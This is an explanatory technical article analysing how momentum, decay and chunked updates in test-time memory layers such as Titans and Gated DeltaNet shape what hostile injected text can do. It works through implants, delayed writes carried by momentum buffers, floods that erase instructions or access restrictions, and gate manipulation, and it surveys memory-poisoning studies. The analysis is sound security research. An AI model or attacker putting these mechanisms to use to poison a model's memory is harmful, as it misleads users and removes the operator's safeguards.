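# How momentum and forgetting change what hostile text can do to a model's test-time memory

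## Memories that are written while a model reads

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most current models are Transformers, whose attention mechanism compares each token with every token before it, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. Newer designs, including Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and Titans, avoid this growth by using a memory of fixed size. Some of their layers keep a matrix of numbers, or a small neural network, which they update as tokens arrive and use to produce their output. This is called test-time memory because the updates happen at inference, when the model is in use.

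Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory for Large Language Models*, call memories that are written while a model reads online, and distinguish them from offline memories, which only training can change. The difference matters for security because an online memory holds traces of whatever text the model reads in use, and some of that text may come from people who wish the user harm. Two parts of the write rule, momentum and decay, govern how long a hostile passage affects the memory. Momentum keeps applying a past write after the passage has ended. Decay removes old content in the same way whether it came from an attacker or the user.

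### One write, by hand

A memory layer computes three vectors from each token: a key k, a value v and a query q. The memory M should return v when the layer gives it k. If M is a matrix, the layer reads from it by computing M q.

Writing starts with a test of recall. The layer multiplies M by the current key and compares the result with the current value. The difference, M k − v, is the recall error, and half its squared length serves as a loss. The gradient of that loss, meaning the direction in which a small change to M would increase the loss fastest, is (M k − v) kᵀ, a matrix that holds every product of an entry of the error with an entry of the key. The layer moves M against this gradient, by an amount that the write strength w sets:

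M ← M − w (M k − v) kᵀ

*Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) calls the gradient "surprise" because it grows the more a token differs from what the memory has already learned.

In a two-dimensional example, M starts as all zeros and w is 0.5. The first token has key (1, 0) and value (2, 1). The memory returns (0, 0), so the error is (−2, −1), and half of the gradient is subtracted from M. The second token is the same as the first, and the third has a different key and value.

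| Token | Key | Value | Recall before the write | Error | Rows of M after the write | Query (1, 0) now returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (−2, −1) | (1, 0) and (0.5, 0) | (1, 0.5) |
| 2, a repeat of 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 0.5) | (−1, −0.5) | (1.5, 0) and (0.75, 0) | (1.5, 0.75) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | (−1, 0) | (0.9, 0.45) | (1.9, 0.45) | (0.93, −0.76) and (0.615, −0.18) | (0.93, 0.615) |

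The repeated token produces half the error of the original and so half the write. The third token's key is not (1, 0), yet it changes the answer for (1, 0) from (1.5, 0.75) to (0.93, 0.615). In general, a write changes what a query q returns by −w times the error times the overlap k · q, which is 0.6 here. A key of (0, 1) would have had no overlap and left the answer unchanged. So a hostile token changes later answers more when its write strength is high, its value is far from the memory's current answer, and its key resembles the keys that later questions look up.

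Space is also limited. A two-dimensional key space has room for only two mutually perpendicular keys, and real layers have the same problem at a larger scale. As Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) point out in *Gated Delta Networks*, collisions between associations are inevitable once a sequence is longer than the key dimension. Some earlier content is therefore lost even without an attacker.

### Old memory, minus something, plus something

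DeltaNet uses the update above, called the delta rule, without modification. Multiplied out, the rule takes the old memory, subtracts part of what the memory returned for this key, and adds part of the new value. Other designs keep this structure but change the last two terms. In the table, r is retention, the share of the memory that survives a step; f = 1 − r is the forget fraction; and m and S are used for momentum, explained below.

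| Design | Start from | Minus | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | M | nothing | v kᵀ |
| Mamba-2 | M | (1 − r) M | v kᵀ |
| DeltaNet | M | w (M k) kᵀ | w v kᵀ |
| Gated DeltaNet | M | (1 − r) M + w r (M k) kᵀ | w v kᵀ |
| Titans, with a matrix as memory | M | f M + w (M k) kᵀ | w v kᵀ + m S |

(The Titans loss lacks the factor of one half, which doubles the gradient; the table absorbs the 2 into w.)

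*MDN* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced Momentum DeltaNet, shows that the rules without momentum are all single steps of gradient descent on slightly different losses. For linear attention, the loss only rewards M k for pointing along v, and *FG$^2$-GDN* (2026) describes that objective as unbounded. In the worked example, if the first token came ten times, linear attention would return ten times its value, (20, 10), whereas the delta rule's output would gradually approach (2, 1) and stop there. The delta rule's subtraction is therefore useful against an attacker, who can easily repeat text. However, *Linear Attention Architectures* (Cerruti, Rieder and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeltaNet can correct individual associations but cannot clear stale content as a whole, which Gated DeltaNet's extra decay term makes possible.

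The memory in Titans can be a network of two or more layers instead of a matrix, and each write is then a gradient step on all of the network's weights. Because every key passes through the same weights, the write no longer reduces to a simple subtraction and addition, and the overlap k · q no longer measures exactly how much one write disturbs another. A network memory can also use an objective other than the recall error. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the dot product between output and value, which is linear attention's objective applied to a nonlinear memory.

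### Momentum, decay and the gates

Momentum adds a second store, the buffer S. At each token the layer multiplies the buffer by the momentum factor m, subtracts the new gradient times w, and adds the whole buffer to M. Each write therefore keeps adding to the memory after its own token, whatever the later tokens contain. With m fixed at 0.5 and no decay, a write of size 1 is followed by additions of 0.5, 0.25, and so on, until the total approaches 2. The write's carried influence, which is its size in the memory some steps later divided by its size when the layer first applied it, then also approaches 2. Behrouz and colleagues added momentum because the gradient can become very small after a few surprising steps, so that the memory misses what comes next. Huang and colleagues wanted it because plain gradient steps lose information quickly, while accumulated gradients keep information from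 further back.

Decay multiplies the memory by a factor r at each step. If r stays at 0.99, an association falls to half its strength after 69 tokens; at 0.9, it takes seven. In the simplest version, one r scales the whole memory, so an implant and the user's instructions fade at the same rate. Kimi Delta Attention, one of the designs that Cerruti and colleagues compare, applies a separate rate to each key channel, so some parts of the memory can fade while others stay.

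The quantities m, w and r can vary. In most of the designs above, gates (small learned functions of the input) recompute them as the model reads. Training fixes the gates' weights, and an attacker who only supplies text cannot change them. But the attacker chooses the tokens that go into the gates, and so has some influence over how strongly a passage is written to memory and how much earlier content the memory forgets, in addition to choosing what the passage contains.

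The papers' symbols conflict enough to need a table. Waide and Lieck (2026) built and tested Decision Titan, a version of Titans that uses recorded experience to choose actions.

| Meaning | Here | Titans | Decision Titan | Momentum DeltaNet | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | M | M | θ′ | S | S |
| Momentum buffer | S | S | s | M | none |
| Momentum factor | m | η | γ | μ | none |
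| Write strength | w | θ | η | β × η | β |
| Forget fraction | f | α | α | 1 − α | 1 − α |
| Retention | r | 1 − α | 1 − α | α | α |

α is the fraction of the old memory that is erased in Titans but the fraction that is kept in Gated DeltaNet, so an α of 0.9 leaves a tenth of the old memory in Titans and nine tenths in Gated DeltaNet. Momentum DeltaNet swaps M and S compared with their use here, and η is the momentum factor in Titans but the write strength in Decision Titan. Ma and colleagues use α and β for the rates of two running averages.

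### Who can write, and for how long

Three kinds of people can get text in front of a model: the user who types to it, the owner of a web page it fetches, and anyone who can edit a document the user shares with it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes attacks by each route on external memories, the databases that software agents keep outside the model. In one attack, ordinary queries alone planted malicious records. In another, the attacker only altered a web page that the agent came across in normal operation.

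The three routes are equivalent for a memory layer because they all end as tokens in the input. An agent with a database has to save a record before anything persists, but a memory layer writes as it reads. A fetched page starts to change M as soon as the layer processes it, unless the write gate is at or near zero.

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) considers one attacker who cannot see the model's weights and writes triggers in plain language, and another who has full access to the model's internals. The first is the realistic case for a web page aimed at a closed commercial model. The second fits open-weight models, since anyone can download one and spend as long as they like searching for effective text.

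How long the damage can last depends on when someone resets M. Waide and Lieck start every episode from the same learned initial memory, so nothing written during one sequence carries over to the next. An operator could instead save M between conversation turns or between a user's visits, and a hostile page read in the morning would then still affect the memory in the afternoon. In the worst arrangement, the operator would start one user's session from a memory that another user's text had altered. The update rules don't require this.

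*Utility Under Attack* (2026), which is also about external stores, explains why lifetime matters so much. An attack on an application without persistent memory can affect only the current request, but with such memory, the payload can take effect later if the system stores and retrieves it. A defender can therefore act when content enters the store or when it is retrieved. A matrix memory largely removes the second option. A database can keep a record's source next to its text and rank the record accordingly, whereas M holds a sum of all past writes, with no label on any of them, and a query returns the blend. Most of the protection then has to come at the write, from the gates or from a filter ahead of them.

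### Three things that can go wrong

Write exposure here means how much and for how long untrusted text can change what the memory returns. It can show up in three ways.

The hostile text may leave an implant, an association that later queries retrieve. Suppose the third token in the worked example came from a web page. The query (0.6, 0.8) returned (0.9, 0.45) before that token and returns (−0.05, 0.225) after it, halfway to the attacker's value. With w at 1, the attacker's value would have replaced the old answer. How long the implant lasts depends on retention and on whether later text writes under similar keys.

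With momentum, hostile text may keep changing the memory after the text has ended. Each of the user's next tokens, though harmless, adds more of the attacker's gradient to M. A filter that checks each token as it arrives would not flag them. Transformers have a loose parallel, though the mechanism differs. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026) reports attacks that still work after a mask has hidden the malicious input from attention, because the retained states of later conversation turns carry the attack's effect.

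Hostile text can also destroy what is already in memory. It can overwrite an association under a similar key, as the third token partly did to the first, or push r down and fade everything at once. A flood, which is a long run of text that need not be hostile, can erase memories through volume alone. Le Mercier and colleagues point out that forgetting is a security problem, since the lost information may include an access restriction or the tag that marks a passage as confidential. If an attacker only destroys memories, a search of the memory for malicious content would find none.

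### The state of the evidence

Nobody appears to have published an attack on Titans, Gated DeltaNet or similar test-time memory layers. Searches of the preprint server arXiv on 4 December 2026 found none, though work may exist elsewhere. The survey by Zhoubian and colleagues suggests that attention has been on other risks. Its table of risks for online memories includes drift, instability, compression loss and interference, but not hostile text.

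The most closely related measurements come from Mamba, whose state follows the same shrink-and-add pattern. Short trigger phrases made Mamba models lose information from earlier in the prompt. Other attack studies are less closely related. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, broke models' refusals with a few gradient steps on hostile examples, but there the person making the request steers the training and the provider discards the new weights after each answer. Their results are evidence that small test-time updates can do harm, but they don't show whether harm persists from one text to another. *BadEngram* (2026) studies a backdoor that an attacker trains into a gated memory component, which requires far more access than an attacker gets through a web page. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) cites experiments in which a few malicious inputs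 badly degraded models that adapt to new data, but those models have no sequence memories.

The best attack data come from external agent memories. *MemoryDojo* (2026) found that poison affected every memory system it tested, but to very different degrees. Inserting the poison halfway through a run, after earlier sessions had filled the memory, generally weakened it without stopping it. The differences between systems seem to come partly from the processing between insertion and retrieval. Memory layers probably differ from one another for similar reasons, but the numbers don't carry over to them, because a database returns whole records and M returns sums.

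Claims about how hostile text affects Titans, Decision Titan, Momentum DeltaNet, ATLAS and Gated DeltaNet therefore have to come from the equations and from experiments on benign text. The equations determine exactly what a write does once m, w and r have values, but not the values that a trained gate would produce on text written to manipulate it.

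## Titans: how past surprise keeps writing after the surprising text ends

Behrouz and colleagues gave Titans a long-term memory with both momentum and decay. Two equations govern it at each token t:

S_t = m_t S_{t−1} − w_t × gradient

M_t = r_t M_{t−1} + S_t

As before, S is the momentum buffer, m the momentum factor, w the write strength and r the retention.

The buffer is meant to keep the memory writing after a surprise, when the gradient can shrink to almost nothing. Behrouz and colleagues compare this with human attention, which one striking moment can hold for a long time. In a later Google post, *Titans + MIRAS*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and Mirrokni (2025) say that momentum should capture relevant later tokens even if none is surprising by itself.

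The post illustrates surprise with a picture of a banana peel in the middle of a financial report. The gradient there is very large, which the post treats as a sign that the memory should prioritize the input. Text planted to manipulate a model is often similarly out of place, such as an instruction in the middle of a product review, and the rule can't distinguish an important anomaly from a planted one. One of the post's newer designs, YAAD, would limit the damage somewhat. It replaces the squared recall error with the Huber loss, whose gradient stops growing once the error passes a threshold. This limits how much a single token can write. The post proposes the change to handle typos, but the limit would apply to hostile tokens too.

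### Following one write forward

Suppose one hostile token produces a write u, and keep m and r fixed afterwards. Suppose also that every later token has a key perpendicular to the hostile one, so that no later write touches the same association. When the layer processes the hostile token, the buffer and the memory both gain u. One token later the buffer holds m u, and the memory holds r u + m u. After another token the memory holds r² u + r m u + m² u. After k tokens, the write's carried influence is

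c(k) = r^k + r^(k−1) m + … + m^k = (r^(k+1) − m^(k+1)) / (r − m)

If r and m are equal, the sum is (k + 1) r^k instead.

| Tokens after the write | m = 0, r = 0.98 | m = 0.9, r = 0.98 | m = 0.9, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.88 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 4.43 | 4.69 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 6.09 | 6.86 |
| 18 | 0.70 | 6.83 | 8.65 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 4.40 | 9.95 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 1.62 | 10.00 |

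With m at 0.9 and r at 0.98, the write grows for 18 tokens, to about 6.8 times its initial size, and falls below that size 125 tokens after it began. Once the momentum buffer has emptied, the write halves every 34 tokens, as it would without momentum, but it is about 12 times larger.

With no decay, the influence approaches 1/(1 − m), which is 10. If w is 0.1 and the key has length 1, the hostile token's own write closes a tenth of the gap between the memory's old answer and the attacker's value, and the buffer closes the rest over later tokens. About half of the gap is closed after six more tokens and 90% after 21, and the memory eventually returns the attacker's value in full.

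With momentum, nine tenths of this write enters the memory after the hostile token has passed. The factor of ten doesn't by itself increase exposure, because a layer with no momentum and w at 1 would store the same value at once. Training also sets w and m together, so a model with strong momentum may well learn weaker writes.

The share of writing that happens after a passage ends is smaller for longer passages. Suppose every token makes a write of the same size under its own unrelated key, with m = 0.9 and no decay. The delayed share is then 59% for a 10-token passage, 18% for 50 tokens, and under 2% for 500 tokens. The after-effect therefore matters most for short injected strings, because a long hostile page does nearly all its writing while the model reads it.

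### How far the formula holds

Real gates vary from token to token, and *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) derives the general formula for the same recurrence. Part of each gradient passes from the buffer to the memory at every later token. The weight of each part is the product of the momentum factors up to that token and the retentions after it, and the gradient's total weight is the sum of these products times w. With constant gates the sum reduces to c(k). The formula matched a token-by-token calculation over 65,536 tokens to within two parts in a million.

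The paper's own design, E²-TTT, is a close relative of Titans, and its settings allow past surprise to carry over for much longer than in the example above. It computes m by raising a gate's output, a number between 0 and 1, to the power 1/32, which pushes m towards 1. If every gate is at its midpoint, m is about 0.979 and r is 0.99975. By the formula, the carried influence then climbs to about 44 some 207 tokens after the write. Trained gates may have other values. As m and r both approach 1, the influence grows by one with every token.

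The memory in Titans is usually a network of several layers. The recurrence applies to each of its weights just as it does to each entry of a matrix, so c(k) still gives the multiple of the hostile gradient that the weights contain. But the network's answers aren't proportional to its weights, so a sevenfold larger change in the weights may not produce a sevenfold larger change in an answer. The hostile write also alters the gradients of later tokens, because the layer computes them from the altered network. A matrix memory would behave more predictably, but Behrouz and colleagues found that it performed worse.

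Assuming that keys are unrelated probably overstates the attack's effect in many cases. If a later token's key overlaps with the hostile one, the attacker's value contributes to that token's recall error, and the token's write counteracts it. The buffer also carries this correction forward, so the correction can overshoot when keys repeat.

### What the buffer does to the harmless text that follows

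In this example, the memory starts at zero, with m at 0.9, w at 0.1 and no decay. Keys have four entries and values are single numbers. An attacker's token trains the memory to return 1 for its key. Three of the user's tokens follow, each with a value of 0.2. All four keys are perpendicular to one another.

| Token | Added under the attacker's key | Added under the user's keys | Memory returns for the attacker's key |
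|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| User's first | 0.090 | 0.020 | 0.190 |
| User's second | 0.081 | 0.038 | 0.271 |
| User's third | 0.073 | 0.054 | 0.344 |

The hostile write continues while the model reads only harmless text, and the memory's output for the attacker's key more than triples. The same updates also write the user's tokens into the memory. At the user's third token, 57% of what the layer adds to M still comes from the attacker's text.

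Both affect the answer to a later question. If the question's query has an overlap of 0.6 with the attacker's key, the attacker's token shifts the answer by 0.06 when the hostile text ends and by 0.21 three tokens later. The memory also holds the user's own associations, so the answer is a blend.

The user's tokens would have written exactly the same amounts if the attacker's token had never appeared. This fits poorly with the stated reason for momentum, which was to store the unremarkable text that follows a surprise. With fixed gates, a matrix memory and unrelated keys, the buffer carries the surprise forward but gives the following tokens no extra weight. They could still gain weight because keys from the same passage may resemble one another, a network memory mixes its writes, and the gates may respond to context. Any of these might explain why momentum helps in practice, and any could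 also let an attacker's text affect how the user's text is stored.

By recording the size of the buffer S at the end of a fetched web page, an operator can estimate how much writing remains. With constant m and no decay, the writing still to come from past tokens equals the buffer times m/(1 − m), or nine times its current contents when m is 0.9.

### Who sets the momentum factor

Most of a short write reaches the memory after the text that caused it has ended, so a later token can stop it. In the example, if m falls to zero at the token after the user's third, the buffer loses its contents and the memory keeps 34% of the attacker's value instead of eventually storing all of it. One such token is enough, because later tokens can't restore what the buffer has lost. What has already reached M stays there until decay or another write removes it.

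Behrouz and colleagues designed the gate to handle changes of subject. The layer computes m from the current token's vector. They expect m to approach 0 when the context changes, so that the last surprise does not affect the memory's update, and to approach 1 when a token is closely related to those just before it.

The attacker controls this gate directly only while the model reads the hostile passage, whose tokens set m. If m stays near 1 for 20 tokens, the buffer holds all 20 writes, whereas a constant m of 0.9 leaves the equivalent of 8.8. After the passage ends, the user's tokens set m. An attacker could still write a passage that leads smoothly into whatever is likely to follow, so that the gate detects no change of context. Whether this works against a trained gate is unknown, and it would depend on what the gate had learned from ordinary text.

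How long a past write persists also depends on the form of the gate. The E²-TTT gate in *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* can barely close. Even when its output is 0.01 before the 1/32 power is applied, m is still 0.87, and it takes five such tokens in a row to halve the buffer. This favours long retention, and an abrupt change of subject does little to stop a past write.

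### Retrieved memory can go back in

Behrouz and colleagues tested three ways to combine the memory with attention, and the one called memory as a context did best on long documents. The model cuts the text into segments and, for each segment, queries the memory as it stood before that segment. It places the retrieved vectors and some fixed learned vectors in front of the segment, runs attention over all of it, and uses the attention output to update the memory. The keys, values and gates therefore all come from vectors that already mix a token with other tokens and with retrieved memory, not from raw tokens.

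This mixing can help the gate, because a vector that carries information about the surrounding text is a better basis for detecting a change of context than a single word would be. Behrouz and colleagues also argue that attention lets the model store only the useful parts of a segment, and a well-trained attention layer might leave out some hostile text. But the mixing also gives the attacker a route to the gate. If the hostile passage and the user's question fall in the same segment, attention can carry the passage into the vectors that set m and w for the user's tokens. Otherwise, it can still reach those vectors through retrieved memory.

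Retrieval can also write an implant back into the same memory under new keys, long after the buffer has lost the original write. When the memory returns the implant for a new segment, the implant can pass through attention into the vectors that the layer writes next. The surprise rule limits this, because an association that the memory already returns correctly produces almost no gradient, but writing the same content under a different key still produces one.

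The loop must replace what decay removes to sustain an implant. With r at 0.98, a 64-token segment removes 73% of an association, so most implants would probably fade even with write-back. With r at 0.999, the loss is only 6%, and a little write-back would help considerably.

The original paper doesn't settle how strong this loop is. In *Titans Revisited*, Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025) rebuilt the model and listed the details left unclear. One is whether the attention output keeps the positions that held retrieved memory or shrinks back to the length of the segment. If the layer keeps those positions and writes them, retrieved content goes straight back into memory. Otherwise, it returns only to the extent that the segment's own tokens have absorbed it.

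The other two arrangements don't have this loop. In the memory-as-a-gate design, the input goes directly to the memory while attention runs alongside. In the memory-as-a-layer design, the memory comes before attention. An implant can still affect later writes in any of the three designs by changing the text the model generates, because that text becomes input to the model.

### Corrections that arrive a chunk late

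Computing each gradient from the memory left by the previous token would require processing the text one token at a time. Titans instead splits the sequence into chunks and computes all the gradients in a chunk from the memory at the start of that chunk. The gates still vary by token, and the writes still accumulate in order. Behrouz and colleagues note that the recurrence is linear within a chunk and nonlinear between chunks. So c(k) is exact for the weights within a chunk, and the hostile write cannot alter other tokens' gradients until the next chunk. Li, Behrouz and colleagues (2025) report in *TNT* that network memories usually use chunks of 16 to 64 tokens.

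Chunking makes it harder for the text to correct an error. Suppose the memory correctly returns 1 for some key. Within a single chunk, a hostile token writes −1 under that key, and a later token restates the correct value. For simplicity, let w be 0.5, with no momentum or decay.

The hostile token's error is 2, so its write lowers the answer from 1 to 0. If the layer updated its memory after every token, the correct token's error would then be −1, and its write would raise the answer to 0.5. A chunked layer computes the correct token's error from the memory at the start of the chunk, which still returned 1. That error is zero, so the token writes nothing and the answer stays at 0. The answer could start to recover only if a later chunk restated the correct value.

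Momentum makes the delay worse, because the buffer carries over from one chunk to the next. Suppose w is 0.1, m is 0.9 and there is no decay. The memory correctly returns 0 for a key until the last token of a chunk pushes the answer towards 1, so the next chunk starts with the memory returning 0.1. By the time that chunk's eighth token restates the correct value, the buffer has raised the answer to 0.57. The layer still computes that token's error as 0.1, because it uses the memory from the start of the chunk, so the correction is less than a fifth as large as it should be.

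Running the same model with smaller chunks may not solve this. Li and colleagues trained a Titans model with 550 million parameters on 64-token chunks, then varied the chunk size at inference. The model predicted text best with 64-token chunks and did worse with smaller ones. A short extra round of training on smaller chunks, which used about 5% of the original computation, fixed the mismatch and allowed chunks of a single token.

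Training with small chunks from the start is slow. A model of 150 million parameters took 19.5 hours to reach a given training loss with 8-token chunks and 3.7 hours with 128-token chunks. But small chunks worked better on ordinary text. Average perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 25.07 with 8-token chunks and 27.13 with 256-token chunks. On this evidence, a developer who chose small chunks for faster correction would lose training speed but not quality.

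TNT combines a global memory, which works in chunks of 2,048 tokens, with local memories that use much smaller chunks. The model regularly resets the local memories to a learned starting state, every 4,096 tokens in the quality tests. An implant in a local memory would last until the next reset at most. An implant in the global memory would survive these resets, and corrections to it could lag by up to about 2,000 tokens.

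Some chunked designs also average the momentum gate over the whole chunk. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* describes LaCT, an earlier system with 512-token chunks, as doing this. Suppose the user's first word sets m to 0 and the other 511 tokens in the chunk set it to 0.98. The average is 0.978, so almost all of the buffer from the previous chunk survives. If each token's gate were applied separately, the user's first word would empty the buffer.

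Titans used separate gates in its experiments but suggests chunk-level gates as a faster option. Some evidence from benign text suggests that averaging gates can do damage that doesn't show up in standard scores. When the E²-TTT paper averaged its momentum and decay gates, the model's success at finding a passkey in 2,000 tokens of text fell from 95.6% to 25.2%, while its perplexity on a standard test barely changed. Averaging didn't always hurt at that length, since LaCT's rule in the same framework scored 99.8%, though its score fell to zero at 16,000 tokens.

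### What momentum is worth on ordinary text

Behrouz and colleagues measured the value of momentum by changing one part of the memory module at a time.

| Version of the memory module | Perplexity (lower is better) | Reasoning accuracy, % | Long-context accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 27.01 | 47.83 | 92.68 |
| Without momentum | 28.98 | 45.49 | 87.12 |
| Without decay | 29.04 | 45.11 | 85.60 |
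| Matrix instead of a network | 28.49 | 46.97 | 85.34 |

Removing momentum lowered long-context accuracy by about five and a half points, close to the drop from removing decay. That is a real loss, but the module without momentum still got 87% right, so dropping momentum to avoid delayed writes would be feasible. The table gives one figure per version and no spread over repeated training runs, so small differences between rows may mean little. It also doesn't show whether momentum helps by carrying large surprises forward or for some other reason.

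Few independent checks of Titans exist. Behrouz and colleagues hadn't released code when Di Nepi and colleagues built their version. Li and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Titans, trained Titans and a plain Transformer at 150 million parameters each. The Transformer predicted text better, with an average perplexity of 23.58 against 25.07 for Titans. Behrouz and colleagues claimed in their preprint's abstract that Titans outperform Transformers, but in the NeurIPS version they wrote that Titans are "effective compared to baselines".

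Di Nepi and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether writes at test time change the model's outputs. They trained a small Titans model on 30% of a collection of news articles, froze everything except the memory, and let it keep updating through its recall loss. Over 50 passes through the data, accuracy and F1, a score that combines precision and recall, changed only in the fourth decimal place. After that, performance slowly got worse. They suggest that the frozen layers, which turn tokens into keys and values, no longer matched the memory as it changed, but they also mention the gates, limited capacity and interference between associations as possible causes.

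The memory did help when it was trained together with the rest of the model. In a separate test, removing it lowered F1 from 0.0431 to 0.0399.

If test-time writes change outputs so little, an implant might also have little effect. This is the best available evidence that the danger could be small, but it is weak. The models were tiny, had around 5% accuracy at filling in masked words, and read sequences of at most 512 tokens. Repeated passes over a set of articles also differ from reading one hostile page and then answering a question about it. An attacker may need the memory to give a wrong answer to only one particular question, which would hardly change an average over many articles.

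## Titans: what the forgetting gate clears and what it leaves

The examples so far held retention fixed. In Titans, a gate changes it at every token by setting the forget fraction f. This is a form of weight decay, the common training technique of shrinking all of a network's weights slightly at each step. Ordinary weight decay uses a fixed rate, but in Titans the rate for the memory's weights depends on the text. Behrouz and colleagues describe this in their Google post as a way for the model to discard information it no longer needs.

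The original paper, by Behrouz and colleagues, makes the stronger claim that the gate can leave past content untouched when f approaches 0 and "clear the entire memory" when f approaches 1. The first part follows from the update rule. The second is true of what M held before the step, but the gate does not act on the layer's momentum buffer.

### A full clear that leaves 59%

At each token, the layer multiplies M by 1 − f and then adds the buffer S. If f is 1, the old memory is erased and the new memory equals S, so any hostile write still in the buffer goes back into memory.

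In this example, an attacker's token writes an implant of size 1, and m is 0.9. The forgetting gate f is 1 at the fifth token after the implant and 0 at every other token. As before, later tokens have unrelated keys.

| Tokens after the implant | f | Implant in the buffer S | Implant in the memory M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.90 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.66 | 4.10 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
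| 6 | 0 | 0.53 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 2.77 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.19 | 4.24 |
| Eventually | 0 | 0 | 5.90 |

Without the clear, the implant would have grown to 10, so the memory still ends up with 59% of that. Eleven tokens after the clear, the implant is already larger than it had been just before. An earlier clear removes less, because more of the write is still in the buffer. Clearing one token after the implant leaves 90% of the full size, and clearing after 22 tokens leaves just under 10%.

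Holding f at 1 for longer helps only gradually. If f stays at 1 for ten tokens, the memory contains only the current buffer during that time, but the implant still grows to 2.29 afterwards.

The momentum gate has the opposite weakness. If it closes at the fifth token while f stays at 0, the memory keeps the 41% that has already arrived. Removing the implant completely requires m = 0 and f = 1 at the same token. A change of context should close the momentum gate and will often be a good time to forget as well, but separate gates set m and f, and no term in the equations links them. Multiplying the buffer by 1 − f as well would let one gate clear both stores, but the memory would then lose recent surprise whenever it forgets.

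### Clearing in the middle of a chunk

Chunked updates cause another problem. If the forgetting gate clears the memory partway through a chunk, the layer still compares the remaining tokens in that chunk with the old memory.

Suppose the memory correctly returns 1 for some key when a chunk starts, the buffer is empty, and a token halfway through sets f to 1. The memory now returns 0. If the user restates the fact later in the chunk, the layer compares it with the 1 the memory returned at the start of the chunk, finds no error and writes nothing, so the memory still returns 0. Only a restatement in a later chunk would produce a write.

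If an attacker planted the old answer, the correction overshoots instead. Suppose an implant makes the memory return 1 when the correct answer is 0. After the clear, the memory already returns 0, but a later token in the same chunk that gives the correct value still has a computed error of 1. With w at 0.1, its write pushes the answer to −0.1, and momentum pushes it lower.

### Floods

The gate can also remove far too much. If a run of text holds f at 0.1 for 30 tokens, the share of older content that survives is 0.9 multiplied by itself 30 times, or 4.2%. The user's facts, the operator's instructions and any implant from an earlier page all shrink together, because one f scales the whole memory. (In an appendix, Behrouz and colleagues write the gate for a matrix memory as a diagonal matrix, which would allow its rows to fade at different rates. Even then, the gate would not select individual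 associations.)

The share of old content that survives depends only on the product of the retentions (1 − f for each token), so a few tokens with high f can erase as much as many tokens with low f. Thirty tokens at f = 0.1 leave 4.2% of the old content. One token at f = 0.96 leaves about the same share, as do about 3,200 tokens of ordinary text at f = 0.001.

The figure assumes that the content had settled in M before the flood began. A write that is still in the buffer survives much better, and an attacker could use this. Suppose the user's fact has grown to its full 10 under m = 0.9, and the attacker writes an implant of size 1 immediately before a 30-token flood with f at 0.1. The formula for carried influence gives the implant a size of 1.31 after the flood, because the buffer kept adding to it. The user's fact has fallen from 10 to 0.42, so the implant is now about three times stronger.

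Forgetting can also make a network memory harder to write to. Consider two layers without bias terms and with the ReLU activation, which passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If decay shrinks both layers' weights to 4.2%, the old answers shrink to 4.2% of 4.2%, or 0.18%. The gradient for each layer is also proportional to the size of the other layer's weights, so the same recall error now produces weaker writes. A flood's writes would put some weight back, and the paper doesn't give enough detail about the network to predict the net effect. If all the weights were exactly zero, the network would have no gradient and could not learn anything further from its recall error.

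### The starting memory fades too

Titans starts every sequence from an initial memory state, M₀, produced by training. *Memory Caching*, a later paper from the same group, describes this state as encoding general knowledge.

Behrouz and colleagues unroll the update rule without momentum as

M_t = β_t M₀ − the sum over past tokens i of w_i (β_t / β_i) × gradient_i

where β_t is the product of all retentions up to token t. Momentum changes the weights on the gradients but leaves the first term as it is. M₀ therefore fades at the same rate as everything the memory held before the first token of the text. After the 30-token flood, 4.2% of it remains, and after a full clear, none does.

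Clearing the memory therefore does not restore its initial state M₀, because the gate can only move the memory towards zero, whatever the value of f. If training stored useful default behaviour in M₀, an attacker who drives f up removes it along with the user's facts. Other designs decay towards a saved anchor, so forgetting returns the memory to a known state.

### What the gate learned, and from what

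Behrouz and colleagues trained their models on FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages selected for educational value, in sequences of about 4,000 tokens. The models were trained to predict the next token, and a gate that forgets useful content raises the loss. Training therefore favours keeping content that helps predict ordinary text. But the training included no hostile passages written to open the gate, so the gate was not trained to resist them.

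The gate could also learn to forget in ways that help on ordinary text but are easy to exploit. If a change of subject usually means that older content no longer matters, forgetting at such changes will improve the model's predictions on average. An attacker could then trigger forgetting with text that looks like the start of a new document. With an open-weight model, the attacker could also search for the token sequences that raise f most.

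How much the memory forgets also depends on sequence length. With f at 0.0001, the memory keeps 67% of its old content over 4,000 tokens, and training might barely penalize losing the rest. Over 100,000 tokens, it keeps less than 0.01%.

Some published results suggest that ordinary filler does not open the gate much. Behrouz and colleagues tested their memory module, without attention, on retrieving a short fact hidden in long distractor text. It retrieved a passkey from 16,000 tokens in 96.2% of cases, although they trained on sequences a quarter as long. If f had averaged 0.001 over that distance, about one ten-millionth of a fact near the start would have survived. Keeping even a tenth of it requires an average f of at most about 0.00014. This calculation treats the memory as a matrix, while the real one is a network, but it suggests that the gate stays almost closed on that kind of text.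 Length alone would then be a poor attack on Titans, and a flood would need text that opens the gate.

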